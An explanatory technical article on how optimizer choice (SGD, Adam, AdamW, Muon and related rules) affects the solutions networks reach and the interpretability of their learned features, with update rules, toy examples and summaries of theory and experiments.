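# How optimizer choice shapes the interpretability of learned representations

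## Optimizers, features and what makes a network readable

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes while a neural network trains. Training starts from random weights. At each step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, scores its errors with a single number called the loss, and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the oldest of the optimizers discussed here, moves the weights directly against the gradient. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba proposed in 2014, rescales the update for each weight separately. Muon, from late 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and rescales the update along whole directions of that matrix.

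Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained network represent, and it mostly ignores which optimizer trained the network. But the optimizer may affect what those parts represent. In a convex problem, one shaped like a single bowl, every working optimizer reaches the same lowest point, so optimizers differ only in speed. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and many different weight settings fit the same data. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the optimizer therefore helps determine which kind of solution training reaches, including how the network structures its representations, and that the field has focused too narrowly on speed when judging optimizers.

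*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a small experiment in which the training images carried two cues, a digit and a pixel feature, that both predicted the label. On test images where the cues disagreed, the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel feature, although both had seen the same data. This shows which cue each network uses, but not whether a person could find that cue by inspecting the network, which is a harder question to answer.

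### The update rules

Write $W_t$ for one weight matrix after $t$ steps, $G_t$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, puts SGD, AdamW and Muon into one formula, which in slightly different letters is

$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W_t - \eta\,D_t .$$

The factor $(1-\eta\lambda)$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step. $D_t$ is the processed gradient, and the optimizers differ in how they compute it.

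**SGD with momentum** keeps a running total of gradients, $M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t$, and sets $D_t = M_t$. With $\beta$ around 0.9, noise from individual batches partly cancels and steady trends add up.

**Adam** keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$M_t = (1-\beta_1)\,G_t + \beta_1 M_{t-1}, \qquad V_t = (1-\beta_2)\,G_t^{2} + \beta_2 V_{t-1},$$

$$D_t = \frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon}.$$

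The squaring, division and square root all work entry by entry. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero ($\hat M_t = M_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$, and likewise for $V_t$), and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Language-model developers commonly use $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a steady gradient of 10, because the update divides each entry by its own typical size. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves, because its average gradient is near zero while the gradient's typical size is not.

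*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that Adam with both moving averages switched off divides each gradient entry by its absolute value, leaving only the sign. The resulting rule, $D_t = \mathrm{sign}(G_t)$, is sign descent, which theorists often study in place of Adam.

**AdamW** uses the same $D_t$ and differs from Adam only in weight decay. The older practice added a penalty on large weights to the loss, so Adam's division also rescaled the resulting shrinking term. AdamW applies the shrinking separately, as in the formula above.

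**Muon**, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced, needs one piece of linear algebra. Any matrix splits as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$: a set of perpendicular input directions (in $V$), a matching set of output directions (in $U$), and singular values (in $\Sigma$) that give the strength with which the matrix carries each input direction to its output direction. Muon forms a momentum matrix as SGD does, throws away $\Sigma$, and steps along

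$$D_t = U_tV_t^\top .$$

Every direction present in the averaged gradient then gets the same strength.

Computing that split exactly at every step would be slow, so implementations approximate it. PyTorch's documentation page *Muon* specifies five iterations of the polynomial $X \mapsto aX + b(XX^\top)X + c(XX^\top)^2X$, with $a=3.4445$, $b=-4.775$ and $c=2.0315$. These Newton–Schulz iterations move the singular values toward one but don't make them exactly one.

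**Shampoo**, an older matrix method, accumulates correlations between the gradient's rows, $L_t = L_{t-1}+G_tG_t^\top$, and between its columns, $R_t = R_{t-1}+G_t^\top G_t$, and sets $D_t = L_t^{-1/4}G_tR_t^{-1/4}$. Without the accumulation, $D_t$ reduces to $U_tV_t^\top$, so Shampoo and Muon are closely related under Bernstein and Newhouse's analysis. They still differ in practice because Shampoo's updates depend on the accumulated correlations.

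The same learning rate produces steps of different sizes under these rules. Adam's $D_t$ has entries of size up to roughly one. For a full-rank matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, Muon's has entries of typical size $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$, which is about 0.016 for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer. A common fix is to multiply Muon's step by $0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$, which brings it to the typical size of AdamW's. Experimenters who compare how far two optimizers moved a network therefore need to report how they set the step sizes.

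### One gradient, three steps

Take a two-by-two layer whose gradient at the first step is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient has singular value 4 along the direction $(1,1)$ and singular value 2 along $(1,-1)$. We ignore momentum and weight decay. The table gives the step direction under each rule, first in the original coordinates and then after rotating both the input and output axes by 45 degrees. This rotation aligns the axes with the two singular directions, so the gradient becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 2.

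| Rule | Step, original axes | Singular values | Step, rotated axes | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$ | 4 and 2 | $\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ | 4 and 2 |
| Sign descent | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 2 and 0 | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 and 1 |
| Muon | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 and 1 | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 and 1 |

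SGD keeps the 2:1 ratio, so the layer changes twice as fast along the strong direction as along the weak one. Sign descent, in the original axes, changes the layer only along the strong direction. Muon changes it equally along both.

The rotated columns matter more for interpretability. Rotating the axes changes the description of the layer but not the function it computes or the loss. SGD and Muon take the same steps as before once their rotated steps are converted back to the old coordinates. Sign descent's step changes from the all-ones matrix to the identity matrix, which remains the identity when converted back, so its step depends on the axes used to describe the weights. *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (Su, 2025) traces this dependence to Adam's treatment of a weight matrix as one long list of numbers.

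The toy case exaggerates because the off-diagonal entries of the rotated gradient are exactly zero, so sign descent gives them no update. If they were 0.01, their updates would be as large as the update for the entry of 4. Adam has less of this effect on entries that fluctuate around zero, because its average cancels them, but it would also enlarge a small entry that kept its sign. Muon's real output also differs from the table. Starting from $G$ divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the five Newton–Schulz rounds turn the singular values 4 and 2 into about 0.69 and 1.11, so the weaker direction ends up larger.

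SGD, sign descent and Muon each take the step that reduces the loss fastest under a limit on the step's size, but they measure size differently. SGD limits the step's Euclidean length, sign descent its largest entry, and Muon (like Shampoo without accumulation) its largest singular value. For $G$, when the step's entries are limited to one, the all-ones matrix gives a first-order decrease of 8, compared with 6 for the identity. But the all-ones matrix has a singular value of 2, twice Muon's limit, and 6 is the largest decrease possible within that limit.

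### What language models use in 2026

Plain SGD is not a serious option for training large language models. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon, Adam and SGD on image networks but leaves SGD out of its language experiments, because SGD does not train GPT-style models effectively in that setting. This limits the evidence on how Adam and plain SGD differ, since controlled comparisons have to come mostly from image classifiers and small networks.

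Language model developers choose between AdamW and Muon. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) lists the pretraining optimizers of prominent models. Every disclosed optimizer is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, but the developers of many closed models have not disclosed theirs. In August, *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) added that Muon and its variants are heavily overrepresented among the highest-scoring models with a known optimizer. The open models GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which have between 355 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, all use Muon. Developers have shifted to Muon largely because it needs less computation. Su cites a 16-billion-parameter model on which Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the computation.

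Language models described as "trained with Muon" are trained with more than one optimizer. Muon applies only to weight matrices, and standard practice restricts it to those in the hidden layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports still using AdamW for the model's embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), prediction head and normalization weights. The part of a Muon-trained model that first brings token information into the network is therefore usually trained with Adam.

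### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as that the text is Python code or that an image contains a curve. Much of the vocabulary here comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to give. They work with the idea that features correspond to directions in activation space. A layer's activations are the list of numbers it outputs for a given input, so they form a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the feature "Python code" has direction $w_1$ and "romance novel" has direction $w_2$, an input with both at strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ produces the activation $x_1w_1+x_2w_2$.

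A neuron is a single coordinate of that space, in layers where the coordinates are special. They usually are special where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and researchers then say that the layer has a privileged basis. By contrast, nothing in the architecture singles out the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. One could rotate that vector, undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and have the same model. In such a space, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes, there is no reason to expect features to line up with the axes. (That holds for the architecture. Sign descent, in the example above, did depend on the axes, which leaves open whether Adam can make coordinates special where the architecture does not.)

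A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models and can arise in two different ways.

One cause of polysemantic neurons is that features can be rotated relative to the neuron axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with Python code along $(1,1)$ and romance novels along $(1,-1)$. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own coordinate. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) stresses that polysemanticity of this kind can occur even when there are no more features than dimensions.

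The other way is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

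The pentagon shows how superposition fits five features into two dimensions, and how it can fail. Let the five directions have length one, with Python code at 0 degrees, romance novels at 72, French text at 144, and two more features after that. If only Python code is present, measuring the activation along each direction gives 1 for Python code, 0.31 for each neighbor and −0.81 for each of the two far corners. Subtracting a small threshold and setting negative values to zero leaves only Python code. But if Python code and French text appear together at full strength, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 at exactly 72 degrees, which is indistinguishable from a weak romance novel feature. Superposition therefore works only if such coincidences are rare. Rotating the axes doesn't solve this, because five features cannot each have their own axis in two dimensions.

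A sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for undoing superposition, is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For the pentagon, the ideal dictionary would contain the five corner directions, and an input with only Python code would need just one of them. But the ambiguity remains. When an input contains both Python code and French text, the sparsest description is "romance novel, strength 0.62", which reconstructs the activation perfectly but names a feature the input doesn't contain.

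### Four meanings of "interpretable"

People use the word for at least four properties that can come apart.

Each neuron may have a single meaning. A researcher can test this by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron and checking whether they share one property. This is the most convenient kind of readability because researchers don't have to search for the right directions in activation space.

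Features can line up with coordinates even when individual neurons have more than one meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a hypothetical set of a hundred neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, with no feature spread over several neurons. Every feature lies exactly on an axis, but every neuron is polysemantic. Conversely, ten neurons could share a single feature and respond to nothing else. Each neuron would then have one meaning, but the feature's direction would run diagonally across all ten axes.

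A sparse dictionary may reconstruct the activations well. Rotating the activations does not affect this property, because one can rotate the dictionary with them. An optimizer that only turned features away from the axes would therefore ruin the two properties above but not this one. A good score does not establish that the dictionary entries are the network's own parts, as the romance-novel error illustrates.

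Finally, the network may reuse its parts across tasks, so that an explanation worked out in one setting also applies in another. The closest common measurement is transfer. Ruan and colleagues froze pretrained image networks, trained a linear classifier on top for new tasks, and found that features learned with Muon transferred better than those learned with Adam or SGD. This is good evidence that the features are useful, but only indirect evidence that they are readable, since a representation can serve many tasks and still be hard to interpret.

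An optimizer could easily improve one of these and worsen another. In the five-feature network, two dedicated axes give two perfectly clean neurons but lose three features, while the pentagon keeps all five features but has no clean neuron. Pascanu and colleagues argue for compact, localized representations because later learning then disturbs them less. Ruan and colleagues see an advantage in the higher effective rank of Muon's representations, which roughly means that they spread over more directions. Both groups may be right about their own goals. But effective rank, like excess kurtosis (a measure of how far a few coordinates stand out from the rest), can be computed without knowing what a single feature means. It may correlate with readability, but someone has to show that it does.

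### The conjecture

The hypothesis to test is that Adam-style optimizers leave a network closer to its initialization than plain gradient descent does, and that this closeness makes the learned representations easier or harder to decompose.

The case for the first half starts from Adam's division, which keeps the step for each weight near the learning rate however large its gradient becomes, so no single weight can move much further than the others. The same division also moves weights that SGD would barely touch. If only a hundred of a million weights have sizable gradients, sign descent still moves all million by $\eta$, for a total straight-line distance of $1{,}000\,\eta$. SGD might move the hundred by $50\,\eta$ each and the others hardly at all, for a distance of $500\,\eta$. Sign descent therefore stays closer to the starting point as measured by the largest change to any weight, but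 goes twice as far in straight-line distance. Weight decay also moves weights away from their starting values. At the peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ and decay of 0.1 that Apte lists for Kimi K2, decay alone would shrink the initial weights to about 37% of their starting size over 50,000 steps.

Staying close to initialization could make a network either harder or easier to read. A network that barely leaves its random starting point may be in the lazy regime, where hidden features stay essentially as they were at initialization, and random features have no obvious reason to be readable. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result that random initialization alone can produce polysemantic neurons, through chance collisions between features, even when there are more neurons than features. On this account, staying close would make the network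 harder to read. But "initialization" can also mean the pretrained weights from which fine-tuning begins, and staying close to those could help by preserving features that researchers have already identified.

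## Which solutions each optimizer prefers, from 2017

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) uses linear models, which are simple enough to solve by hand, to show that optimizers can reach different solutions when several fit the data perfectly.

### One training example, three solutions

Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, whose two features have the values 2 and 1. The model's score is $2w_1+w_2$ and should equal 1, so every point on the line $2w_1+w_2=1$ fits perfectly. Both weights start at zero, the loss is the squared error, and the steps are small. The gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), because the first weight affects the score twice as much as the second. Gradient descent therefore keeps the weights in a 2:1 ratio and ends at (0.4, 0.2). Sign descent moves both weights equally and ends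 at (1/3, 1/3). Coordinate descent, an older method that changes only the weight with the largest gradient, leaves the second weight at zero and ends at (0.5, 0).

| Rule | Solution | Euclidean length (L2 norm) | Largest weight (L-infinity norm) | Sum of sizes (L1 norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | **0.447** | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sign descent | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.471 | **0.333** | 0.667 |
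| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

Each rule reaches the solution that is smallest in one of the three norms. For gradient descent, this holds in any such least-squares problem. Wilson and colleagues point out that every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so SGD started from zero can only reach weights of that form. Only one exact fit has that form, and it is also the shortest. Momentum and small batches don't change this. Their result for Adam and its relatives RMSProp and AdaGrad covers only problems where some exact fit gives every weight the same size, with signs opposite to those of the first gradient. All three methods then reach that fit, which is (1/3, 1/3) in the example.

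The L-infinity preference works against sparse solutions, which are those with many zero weights. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest weight, so raising the other weights to that size doesn't increase the norm, and any feature that helps at all gets full weight. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, so the solution with the smallest L1 norm puts all its weight on the most useful feature. Suppose the training example had a third feature with the value 0.01. The smallest L1 solution would give it a weight of 0, and the smallest L2 solution would give it 0.002. The smallest L-infinity solution would give it 0.332, the same as the other two features, although it would supply only about 0.3% of the score.

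Wilson and colleagues constructed an artificial dataset on which adaptive methods fail. The first feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the next two features are always 1. Each example also has features that appear in no other example, one if its label is positive and five if it is negative. Adaptive methods give weights of the same size $\tau$ to the first three features and to the features unique to each training example. On a new example only the first three features matter, and the score is $\tau(y+2)$. This is positive whether the label $y$ is +1 or −1, so the model classifies every new example as positive. SGD makes no errors as long as the positive examples number more than a third of the negative ones.

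SGD also did better in their experiments on real tasks, but by less. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the best SGD network had a test error of 7.65%, against 9.60% for the best adaptive method. On a character-level model of *War and Peace*, SGD had the lowest test loss, but RMSProp came close. These differences in test performance don't by themselves show what the networks represented.

### Margins

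Classifiers usually train on a loss that falls toward zero as the correct score rises but never reaches it, such as $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing this loss by making its weights larger, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. To describe that direction, theorists use the margin, which is the score of the worst-classified training example after rescaling the weights to size one:

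$$\gamma(w)=\min_i\frac{y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle}{\|w\|}.$$

The margin depends on the norm in the denominator. Maximizing it means finding the smallest weights, in that norm, that give every example a score of at least 1. For the single example above, the best directions are therefore again those of the three solutions in the table.

In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that if each step an optimizer takes is the steepest one as measured by some norm, a linear classifier trained with the exponential loss on separable data ends up maximizing the margin in that norm. This holds for any starting point and any small enough step size. It happens because an example's loss shrinks exponentially as its score rises. Late in training, an example with a score of 10 contributes about 150 times as much to the gradient as one with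 a score of 15, so each step depends almost entirely on the examples with the lowest scores and raises those scores as much as possible for a step of its size in that norm.

This correspondence doesn't always hold with the squared loss. Gradient descent still ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point in L2 distance. But Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with a different norm in which the endpoint depends on the step size, and even infinitely small steps don't lead to the closest fit in that norm. So sign descent reaches the smallest L-infinity solution in the two-weight example partly because the problem is simple.

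Adam isn't exactly steepest descent in any norm, because it divides one running average by another. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that it still maximizes the L-infinity margin of a linear classifier if it uses the whole dataset at each step, its learning rate shrinks over time, and $\epsilon$, the small constant in its denominator, is zero. It can do this in polynomial time, whereas gradient descent approaches its own maximum margin far more slowly.

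AdamW's weight decay stops the weights from growing forever, so its result has a different form. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, showed that if full-batch AdamW converges, the final point satisfies the first-order conditions (the KKT conditions) for minimizing the loss while keeping every weight's absolute value at or below $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. At such a point, every weight either has a zero gradient or equals $\pm1/\lambda$. With a decay of 0.1, the limit is 10. At a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, a weight that started at zero and always had the same gradient sign would reach only about 6.3 after 50,000 steps, so the limit may matter little in practice. In the two-weight example, this result wouldn't single out a solution, because all three solutions have zero gradient and weights well under 10.

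### Why two theorems about Adam disagree

Zhang and colleagues' result seems to contradict an earlier one. In *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) proved that RMSProp and a version of Adam without momentum move toward maximizing the L2 margin, as gradient descent does. Their proof applies to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Networks with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and no bias terms have this property.

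The two results differ because Wang and colleagues kept $\epsilon$ positive. PyTorch and similar libraries set it to about $10^{-8}$. If two weights have steady gradients of 0.001 and 0.01, $\epsilon$ is negligible and both get an update of about 1. But as a classifier's loss approaches zero, so do its gradients. Once these gradients fall to $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-11}$, $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator, and the updates are about 0.0001 and 0.001, proportional to the gradients as in gradient descent. A theorem about infinitely long training describes this final phase. Zhang and colleagues argue that people seldom train long enough to reach it, which makes $\epsilon=0$ the more realistic assumption even though no real implementation uses it.

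In 2026 theorists extended the $\epsilon=0$ result to networks. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam heads for an L-infinity margin and Muon for a margin defined by the largest singular value of any weight matrix. Muon's preference spreads strength over singular directions for the same reason that Adam's spreads it over weights, since only the largest one counts. They also covered the usual practice of training matrices with Muon and everything else with Adam. The combined norm is

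$$\max\left\{\frac{\eta_{\text{Adam}}}{\eta_{\text{Muon}}}\,\max_k\|W_k\|_{\text{spectral}},\ \|u\|_\infty\right\},$$

where the $W_k$ are Muon's matrices and $u$ holds Adam's weights. The ratio of the two learning rates is part of the norm, so changing it changes which solutions count as small.

The proof assumes that the learning rate decays, that the direction of the weights converges, and that the network is smooth, which rules out ordinary ReLU units. Gronich and Vardi also trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even, using both a smooth squared ReLU and the ordinary one. With both activations, gradient descent achieved the largest L2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest L-infinity margins.

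The solution Adam prefers also depends on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step provably reaches the L2 solution instead of the L-infinity one. Sign descent with momentum doesn't change with batch size in this way. The result that Adam prefers L-infinity solutions therefore applies to full batches, and it could be a poor guide to training runs with small, noisy batches.

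### What depth changes

In a linear model each weight belongs to one input feature, so the size of the weights shows directly how much the model uses each feature. A second layer weakens that link. Suppose each feature in the two-weight example now passes through two weights in a row, giving a total effect of $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. For a given $\beta_i$, the L2 norm is smallest when the two factors are equal in size, which makes $u_i^2+v_i^2=2|\beta_i|$. The squared L2 norm of all the weights is then twice the L1 norm of $\beta$, so the smallest solution is the sparse one, (0.5, 0). Under the L-infinity norm, equal factors have size $\sqrt{|\beta_i|}$ and only the largest counts, so the solution remains (1/3, 1/3). The second layer therefore turns gradient descent's mild preference into a preference for sparse solutions, while sign-based methods still prefer spread-out ones.

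For full matrices, the counterpart is low rank, meaning that the matrix uses few directions. Gunasekar and colleagues studied gradient descent on a matrix written as a product of two factors. They linked gradient descent's bias to a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which favors low-rank matrices.

The theorems for networks, however, guarantee only first-order conditions, which several very different solutions can satisfy. In the two-layer example, $\beta=(0,1)$ also satisfies them, although it puts all the weight on the less useful feature. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *The Rich and the Simple*, that a margin result doesn't show what kind of features a network has learned.

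Optimizers can also lead to different solutions in training runs of ordinary length. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) used SGD, Adam and Muon to train four kinds of network to forecast stock volatility, a task on which the three optimizers reach almost the same test error. They gave the optimizers identical starting weights and batches. In 11 of 12 comparisons, two networks that differed only in optimizer disagreed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeated runs of a single optimizer did. Their predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. The exception was the transformer trained with Adam versus Muon, which is the comparison closest to current language models.

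### The rich and the simple

Earlier work had found that networks trained with SGD often learn simple rules even when a more complex rule would work better, a tendency called simplicity bias. Vasudeva and colleagues asked whether Adam shares it. They designed a problem with two classes of points in the plane. In one version, the negative class is a single cluster centered at (−0.375, 0), and the positive class is two clusters centered at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the negative cluster. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and only their incoming weights are trained.

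They proved that with gradient descent every neuron ends up pointing left or right along the horizontal axis, so the boundary is a straight line and the network doesn't use the vertical coordinate. With sign descent, the neurons that push the output toward the positive class split into two groups, one pointing diagonally up and the other diagonally down, which bends the boundary. As in the two-weight example, a neuron that starts slightly above the horizontal has a small vertical gradient, but sign descent makes the vertical step as large as the horizontal one. For neurons that push the output toward the negative class, the vertical component changes sign at every step and cancels out.

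The theorem assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss, and it covers Adam only without averaging. They proved a weaker result for Adam with heavy averaging. On a noise-free version of the problem, its boundary is still more bent than gradient descent's. In networks trained on 5,000 data points, the bent boundary raised test accuracy by 0.32 percentage points, so the two optimizers performed about equally well despite learning clearly different functions.

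The gaps are much larger on datasets with a spurious feature, a cue that correlates with the label in training but not in general. In one test, images of the digit 0 had a small red patch in the corner and images of 1 and 2 had a green one. When the experimenters swapped the colors at test time, the SGD network was 66.6% accurate and the Adam network 86%. The SGD network also agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

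Another test used images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit matched the label in 95% of images. Vasudeva and colleagues report accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst, typically one where the digit and vehicle disagree.

| Worst-group accuracy | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.81% | 14.17% |
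| Digit blacked out | 1.66% | 20.63% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.04% | 84.66% |

Both original networks do far worse than guessing, so the Adam network also relies heavily on the digit. The last row is more informative about representations, because retraining only the last layer shows what information the hidden layers already contain. Even the SGD network contains a good deal of information about the vehicle that its output hardly uses. Its answers alone would wrongly suggest that it had not learned to tell cars from trucks.

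A third test used artificial strings of 50 bits. The label depended on a complex function of eight bits, and one other bit was a simpler cue with a correlation of 0.9. After last-layer retraining, the correlation with the complex function was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam, while the correlation with the simple cue was 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks, two with photographs and two with text.

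One mechanism can explain both these results and the seemingly opposite finding of Wilson and colleagues, who blamed adaptive methods for relying on spurious features. Adam boosts features with weak gradients. In the 2017 dataset, the weak features were accidents of individual training examples, and boosting them hurt. In the 2025 datasets, the spurious cue was strong and easy to learn, while the feature that generalizes was weak and needed boosting.

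### One direction at a time, or all together

The same trade-off appears with Muon. *To Use or not to Use Muon* analyzes a two-layer linear network that starts with very small weights and has to learn a matrix with several singular values. Gradient descent learns the matrix's singular directions one after another, starting with the strongest, while Muon learns them all at the same speed.

A single direction is enough to see why. Let $s$ be its target strength and let each layer carry it with strength $u$, so that the network's current strength is $u^2$. Under gradient descent

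$$\frac{du}{dt}=u\,(s-u^2).$$

The factor $u$ appears because the gradient for one layer passes through the other. When both layers are near zero, learning is very slow at first, and $u$ then grows exponentially at a rate set by $s$. Suppose two directions have targets of 4 and 1, and $u$ starts at 0.01 for both. The stronger direction is half learned at time 1.3, when the weaker one has reached only 0.14% of its target. The weaker one is half learned at time 4.6. Between those times, the network behaves as though only the stronger direction existed.

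Spectral GD, the paper's name for Muon with an exact matrix split and no momentum, sets the strength of every direction in the gradient to one, so $du/dt=1$ until $u^2$ reaches $s$. The weaker direction is fully learned at about time 1 and the stronger at about time 2, so the network never has a stage in which it uses only the strongest direction. The paper proves a similar contrast for a simplified form of attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different positions. Gradient descent trains the attention heads, which are parallel copies of that operation, one by one, while Spectral GD trains them together.

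Learning everything at once is faster, but it can prevent a network from finding structure that several tasks share. One experiment tested this on a network with seven input sources and seven output domains. The numbers 1 to 4 were encoded differently in each source, and all seven sources fed one shared hidden layer. The network had to map each number to the same fixed vector for every source and output domain. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output, and both SGD and Spectral GD fit those 14 perfectly. The SGD network was also correct on the unseen combinations, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the number needed for the task. The Spectral GD network failed on most unseen combinations, and its hidden layer used many more directions.

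A small transformer behaved similarly when trained to continue a sequence that steps around a circle of eight numbers with a fixed skip, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 for a skip of 2. The training skips were 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, the model predicted sequences with a skip of −2 nearly as well as those with a skip of 2, but with Muon it did poorly on −2. The SGD model relied mostly on one attention head, while the Muon model used both heads about equally. Presenting the data in a helpful order did not fix Muon's failure, but training the weights in stages helped.

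SGD's simplicity bias can also hurt, as happened in a variation of the earlier experiment with a digit and a label-revealing pixel. In the original version, Muon began to use the pixel early in training, so SGD did better than Muon on images without the pixel. It also did better than Adam. When the experimenters made the pixel brighter, it became the strongest signal and SGD learned it first. Muon then did better than SGD because it was learning the digit at the same time. Whether simplicity bias helps therefore depends on whether the strongest pattern in the data is also the one that generalizes, and nobody knows in advance how often that is true of text from the internet.

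### Noise and sparse features

Most of the theory above treats gradients as exact. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) argue that SGD's noise also biases training toward certain solutions. With a large learning rate, the training loss often levels off while the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss. They found that a longer plateau leads to better test accuracy once the learning rate drops. On one image network, test error ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the step size and its schedule.

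They attribute this to multiplicative noise. In a network where each feature passes through two weights in a row, the noise in one weight is proportional to the other weight, so a feature with small weights gets little noise. Multiplicative noise tends to shrink weights. For example, a quantity that goes up by 50% and then down by 50% ends at 75% of its original size. The gradient restores features that the data require, and the rest decay toward zero. Earlier theory shows that, under suitable conditions, this process finds the sparsest solution for these simple networks.

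For general networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues conjectured that the noise reduces how strongly the output depends on the weights wherever the data allow it. In a ReLU network, this would favor neurons that are active on few training examples. Their experiments on deeper networks were consistent with this conjecture. The later margin theorems don't settle it, because they mostly analyze full-batch training, where this noise is absent. The conjecture also compares large and small steps within SGD, so showing that SGD gives sparser features than Adam would require comparing them directly at matched loss.

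### Predictions for readability

These experiments tracked where neurons point in the plane, but did not otherwise examine whether a person could understand the parts of a network. Their implications for interpretability are therefore predictions.

Networks trained with Adam or Muon should represent more of the weakly predictive properties of their inputs than networks trained with SGD. That could mean more superposition, and a sparse autoencoder would then need a larger dictionary. An SGD network should be easier to describe, but partly because it represents fewer features, and it may lack the one a researcher is looking for.

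These preferences could make individual neurons easier or harder to interpret. Adam's L-infinity preference should spread a neuron's incoming weights over many inputs, which makes it harder to work out the neuron's role from its weights. In the three-cluster problem, though, sign descent's diagonal neurons respond mainly to one positive cluster each, while gradient descent's rightward neurons respond to both. Sign descent therefore produced the cleaner neurons if the meaningful features are the clusters, but gradient descent did if they are the coordinates. If Andriushchenko and colleagues' conjecture holds, large-step SGD should produce neurons that are active on few inputs. Those inputs would be quicker to collect and compare, but a rarely active neuron can still be polysemantic.

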